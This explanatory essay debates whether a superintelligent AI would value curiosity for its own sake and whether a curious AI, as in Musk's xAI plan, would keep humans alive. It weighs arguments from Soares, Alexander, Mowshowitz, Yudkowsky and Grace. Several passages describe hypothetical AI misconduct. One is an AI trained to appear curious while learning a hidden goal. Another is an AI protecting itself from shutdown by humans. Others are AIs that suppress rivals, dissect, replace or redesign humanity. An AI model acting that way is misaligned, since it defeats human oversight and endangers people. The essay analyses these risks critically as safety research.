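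lumpenspace's argument starts from the costs of a narrow goal. An AI that wants only paperclips must keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must also resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and compete with rivals that pursue intelligence and capability directly. lumpenspace expects the rivals to win over time, leaving minds that value understanding and capability for their own sake. The essay's main example is humanity. Evolution favoured an urge to explore the next valley only because it helped people survive and reproduce, but that urge became a wish to map the oldest light in the universe.

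Humans are good evidence that a mind can come to value a means as an end, but they are weaker evidence that this has to happen. Evolution couldn't give people a built-in way to calculate the value of information, and every child has to learn about the world from the start. An AI that can copy what others have learned isn't under the same pressure to develop curiosity.

The claim that AIs with narrow goals would lose to their rivals is also doubtful. An AI that wants paperclips can pursue knowledge just as hard as its rivals for as long as knowledge helps it win, and it hardly needs to think about paperclips until it has won. A rival that values knowledge for itself will sometimes spend resources on knowledge that gives it no advantage. Selection would favour that rival only if the extra investigation proved useful more often than a calculating agent had expected.

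New beliefs about the world don't always change what someone wants. A thirsty chemist who knows that atoms are mostly empty space still wants water. But losing a religious faith can change a person's aims completely, so lumpenspace may be right about some goals and not others.

One commenter objected that competition doesn't always favour intelligence, citing the enormous success of ants. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, the commenter argued, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

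Competition might also end early if a single AI with a narrow goal won a decisive advantage and then suppressed every rival. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux". Lumpenspace answers that keeping control for ever would take a great deal of intelligence. That is probably true, but the AI could value that intelligence purely as a means to its goal.

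Even if the selection argument succeeded, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it concerns only which minds are possible. Soares's point about the inference would also hold, because the essay gives a separate reason to expect curiosity as an end and doesn't derive it from the need for curious behaviour.

### Curiosity by design

Developers might also deliberately try to make an AI curious. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a critique of the plans of Elon Musk's AI company, describes why it would be hard to know whether they had succeeded. In its example, developers reward an AI for every act that seems curious and punish it for every act that doesn't. The AI then finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity they can think of. It might still have learned to want something else, such as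 knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, with extra weight for the atoms that people find interesting. While the AI's powers are limited, that goal leads to the same expeditions as the intended one.

A chatbot's manner is even weaker evidence. A model that calls a question fascinating learned to write from people who use the word, and its developers may have rewarded an enthusiastic tone. It might behave no more curiously than a model that answers flatly. Researchers could test for a drive by checking whether the model will give up some reward for useless information, much as experimenters have done with people. Even a model that always did so might not want to stay curious.

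## Whether a curious superintelligence would keep humans around

Some people expect that a superintelligence that loved discovery for its own sake would keep humans alive, because there is so much about humanity to be curious about. In a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares replied that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive, but he didn't elaborate. By mid-July 2023, about six weeks later, Elon Musk had made the same hope central to the safety plan of his new company, xAI.

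### Musk's version

Musk said in 2023 that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because a universe with humans is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", a conjecture that teaching an AI to be good makes it easy to flip it into the opposite. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sees little evidence for the effect. He adds that if it were real, a curious AI could flip too, and its preference for boring moon dust over interesting cities might lead it to sterilise Earth.

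In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI faithful to this mission would want to see how humanity develops. When Patel pressed him on why it would care about human consciousness, he said these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. In July he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that he thought a truth-seeking and curious AI would "foster humanity", though he still put the risk from AI and robots at "not zero".

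Musk repeated the argument to his biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that aired on October 20, 2026. He said a curious AI might prefer to see humanity go on developing and spread to other planets, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a fuller Chinese version, includes his further claim that such a civilisation would hold far more information than a barren universe.

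According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of his appearance on the podcast *God Coded*, in December he also praised a different goal, which he had heard years before at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico. Under this goal, an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, provided people don't harm each other. The goal is defined in terms of humans, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI finds them interesting.

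Like Musk, Jürgen Schmidhuber connects curiosity with safety. Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for learning progress, expects artificial scientists to be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, and to want to protect it, at least until they understand it.

### What the hope assumes

With its steps written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI values knowledge for its own sake.
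2. Humans interest it.
3. Keeping humans alive serves that interest better than any alternative.
4. The interest lasts.
5. The lives it preserves are good ones.

Soares's main argument concerns the first premise, because it removes one reason to believe that any capable AI would value knowledge in this way. Musk could accept that argument entirely, since he proposes to make an AI curious on purpose. In a footnote, Soares denies the third premise, and this objection would apply even to an AI that loved discovery as much as any human scientist.

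### What humans would cost

Musk gave his best argument when Patel asked why an AI would choose humans over whatever it could turn them into. He replied that variety matters as well as number. Eliminating humanity, he said, would free resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical. It would also destroy the information associated with humanity, and the AI would never see what humans would have become.

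If that is right, humans only have to be more interesting than whatever else an AI would do with the resources they use to be worth keeping, even if it could make more interesting creatures. An AI with the whole solar system available could build those out of another planet. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving it alone would hardly slow the AI down.

Destroying humanity would also be irreversible. An AI can't know what questions it will have in a thousand years, and humanity is the only known technological civilisation. An agent that cares about information has a reason to keep an irreplaceable source of evidence, at least while keeping it uses few resources. This is probably the most persuasive argument for hoping that a curious AI would keep humans around, and it doesn't require the AI to be fond of humans.

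Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk compares humans only with trivial alternatives, such as rocks and identical robots. He points out that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. This doesn't quite answer Musk, because the AI could do that and keep humans as well. Patel suggested such a future, with humans staying on Earth while a million kinds of robot get their own star systems.

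A bigger problem for Musk is that an AI could study humans using fewer resources than it would take to keep them around. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If crude simulations were enough, it might use something like the citizens in the game *SimCity*, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds wouldn't be human. An AI that cared about its own history could keep a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged.

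Whether a curious AI would learn more by replacing humans with a substitute depends on what else it could do with the resources it saves. Suppose living humans use 100 units of resources a year and provide 50 units of knowledge, while a simulation of them uses 10 units of resources and provides 40 units of knowledge. Replacing the humans would free 90 units of resources for other research, and the AI would learn more overall if that research produced more than 10 units of knowledge a year.

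| Knowledge from each unit spent on other research | Keep the humans | Simulate them and spend the other 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 40.9 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 58 |

In the top row, the AI has almost run out of other interesting things to do, and it keeps the humans even though the simulation is far more efficient. In the bottom row, it replaces them. So Musk's point that humans use few resources helps his case only if extra resources are nearly worthless to the AI. They might never be worthless to a mind that always has another question. Alexander jokes that his curious superintelligence would eventually take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator.

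A simulation may not be as good a substitute. A crude one can't reveal much that its builder didn't put into it, and a real population might do something the builder never thought of. But a detailed scan would keep many of the AI's options open, which weakens the argument from irreversibility. And if the simulation were faithful enough, it might contain someone who could suffer.

A new superintelligence would at first have only the energy and materials it could get on Earth, not those of a whole solar system. Humans would be competing for the same resources and might also try to switch it off or build a rival. A curious AI can't learn anything once it has been switched off, so it would have the same reason to protect itself as Russell's coffee robot. Mowshowitz faults Musk for not explaining why curiosity would outweigh such pressures. To survive that period, humans would have to be interesting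 enough to outweigh both the danger they posed and the resources they used.

### Interesting to whom, and for how long?

A curious AI might not be curious about the things that interest people, though people naturally assume it would be. Alexander hopes that humans are more interesting than moon rocks in some objective sense, because their behavior is more complex and harder to predict. But the most complex thing about humans might be how their fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. Under some formal definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than any person. A superintelligence drawn to noise, like the agents drawn to a noisy television, might therefore want to replace people with noise.

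Wanting to understand the universe could be even worse for humans than wanting to find it interesting. Musk switches between these two goals as though they were the same. Mowshowitz points out that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to establish is "nowhere". More generally, an AI could make the universe easier to understand by removing the complicated parts. For instance, Alexander's AI that wants to know the position of every atom might empty the solar system so that it had no positions left to get wrong.

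Even an AI with the right sort of interest might lose it. Schmidhuber says AIs will be fascinated by life only until they understand it, as one would expect from his reward for learning progress, which runs out when there is nothing left to learn. Alexander compares humans to laboratory rats. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. He suggests that an AI might likewise start to wonder about sentient lizard-people after a thousand years of studying human flourishing.

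Musk could reply that humanity is still changing, so an AI would never finish studying it. People write new books and invent new technologies, and a civilisation on several planets would presumably produce more of both. This would keep an AI interested if it cared about every event. But an AI that cared about learning progress would need patterns it hadn't mastered. It might understand the general principles of human behaviour quite soon, and find the remaining surprises no more instructive than static on a television. Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would take to reach that point. The interest in humans that Schmidhuber forecasts would protect them only until then, or perhaps for longer if the AI had some other reason to care.

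### A life worth preserving

Musk hopes for more than human survival. In 2023 he said he wanted an age of plenty, and Alexander asks why a curious AI would provide one. Such an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

An AI might instead be curious about how humanity develops when left alone. Like a field biologist who tries not to disturb the animals because interference would spoil the observations, it would leave people much as they are. It would also have no reason to cure their diseases. But watching is a slow way to learn what causes what, which is why scientists run experiments. A mind that wanted as much knowledge as possible would probably want to intervene.

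Musk compares humans living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees living alongside humans. He told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones instead, and he told Isaacson that a superintelligence might be about as interested in ruling humans as humans are in managing the affairs of chimpanzees. Patel had already remarked that humans try to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. The comparison also overstates the role of curiosity. Much of the support for protecting chimpanzees comes from people who care what happens to them, whereas scientific curiosity is one reason researchers kept chimpanzees in laboratories.

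When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation if it had the right values, and that he would tell it not to forget. In the interview with The Economist, he said that developers should try to make an AI care about humanity and want people to be happy. These are sensible aims, but they require values in addition to curiosity. If xAI could reliably make an AI care about human happiness, that concern would provide most of the protection people need, and the AI wouldn't need to find them interesting.

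Humans might fare worse if an AI found them extremely interesting than if it found them slightly interesting. An AI that wanted humanity to be as fascinating as possible would have a reason to redesign it, and Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy the result. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a horrible outcome if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. They think it would most likely just kill everyone. The most plausible story they can tell in which humans go on living, which they don't consider a happy ending, is that an AI keeps records of the dead, and distant aliens eventually buy a copy and run the people in it for their own purposes.

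None of this shows that a curious AI would be more dangerous than every alternative, and Musk says only that trying to make an AI curious is better than not trying. Alexander compares Musk's plan with building an AI that follows orders. Someone could order such an AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but nobody could stop an AI whose only goal was curiosity. Musk thinks it would be foolish to expect to control something vastly more intelligent than humans, so he presumably wouldn't rely on the order to stop. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people don't yet have to hope that an AI will find them worth keeping. They could still ask for an international ban on building superintelligence.

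### Would a little interest be enough?

A more modest hope is that humans might survive even if they matter very little to an AI. If one of its many preferences favoured them, and it spent a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference, people could live far better than they do today. Humans wouldn't have to be the best use of those resources, provided the AI gave each of its preferences some share. This also fits real minds fairly well, since people spend time and money on things they care about only slightly.

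Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that even a small preference of the right kind is hard to get. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever they read about, as humans seem to. They also argue that preferences affect one another. People who love nature might want to remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI with a slight wish to preserve humans might change them to suit its other preferences.

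They then suppose that an AI does have a slight desire for "free people" to get what they want. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them. Musk's goal of maximising human freedom of action leaves similar questions open, such as whether an AI should count the freedom to give up one's freedom, or how it should weigh a few people with enormous power against many with a little.

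Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these are examples, not predictions. The examples show that "caring a little" can mean many things, most of which people wouldn't choose, but they don't show how likely each one is. Even if most interpretations are bad, training might favour one of the few good ones, because human writing contains a great deal about what people mean by freedom. But the AI would have to care about that meaning as well as understand it, and curiosity gives it a reason only to understand it.

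### One human value among many

Yudkowsky made a claim that underlies this disagreement in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future shaped by most human values, but not all of them, could lose nearly everything that makes it worth having. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition would work out the best possible experience and then repeat it forever. Each repetition might be wonderful, but most people would think such a future had gone badly wrong.

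An AI that shared only human curiosity would never settle for repeating one perfect day, because it would always want to find out something new. But it might not value friendship, kindness or pleasure, and it might fill the universe with investigation that nobody consciously experienced. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI of roughly this kind, which pursues a strange version of curiosity without consciousness and keeps a version of humanity that it has edited to its liking. So even if Soares's opponents were right that a capable AI must share human curiosity, it could still lack the other parts of what he calls Fun.

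The boredom example is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider it a plausible outcome. They say engineers who could give an AI every other human value could almost certainly make it value novelty too. Nor do they think anyone would have to write out a perfect list of human values. In theory, developers could build an AI that wants to do what people mean and let it work out the details, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect current training methods to achieve this.

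In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned the claim. Human faces are complex and fragile too, in the sense that a small mistake can make a picture of one look monstrous. Yet machine learning systems produce convincing faces after training on enough examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Perhaps they could learn human values equally well, with errors too small to matter much.

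This is a good reason not to infer disaster from complexity alone. The comparison is weaker for a superintelligence that pursues its goals as hard as it can. A system that draws typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searched for the most face-like image possible could produce an image that exploits every error in what it had learned. How much a small error matters therefore depends partly on how far the AI pushes its values beyond the situations it learned them from. In any case, Grace's argument is about an AI that has learned human values almost correctly, and an AI that values only knowledge would lack nearly all of them, however accurately it had learned to be curious.
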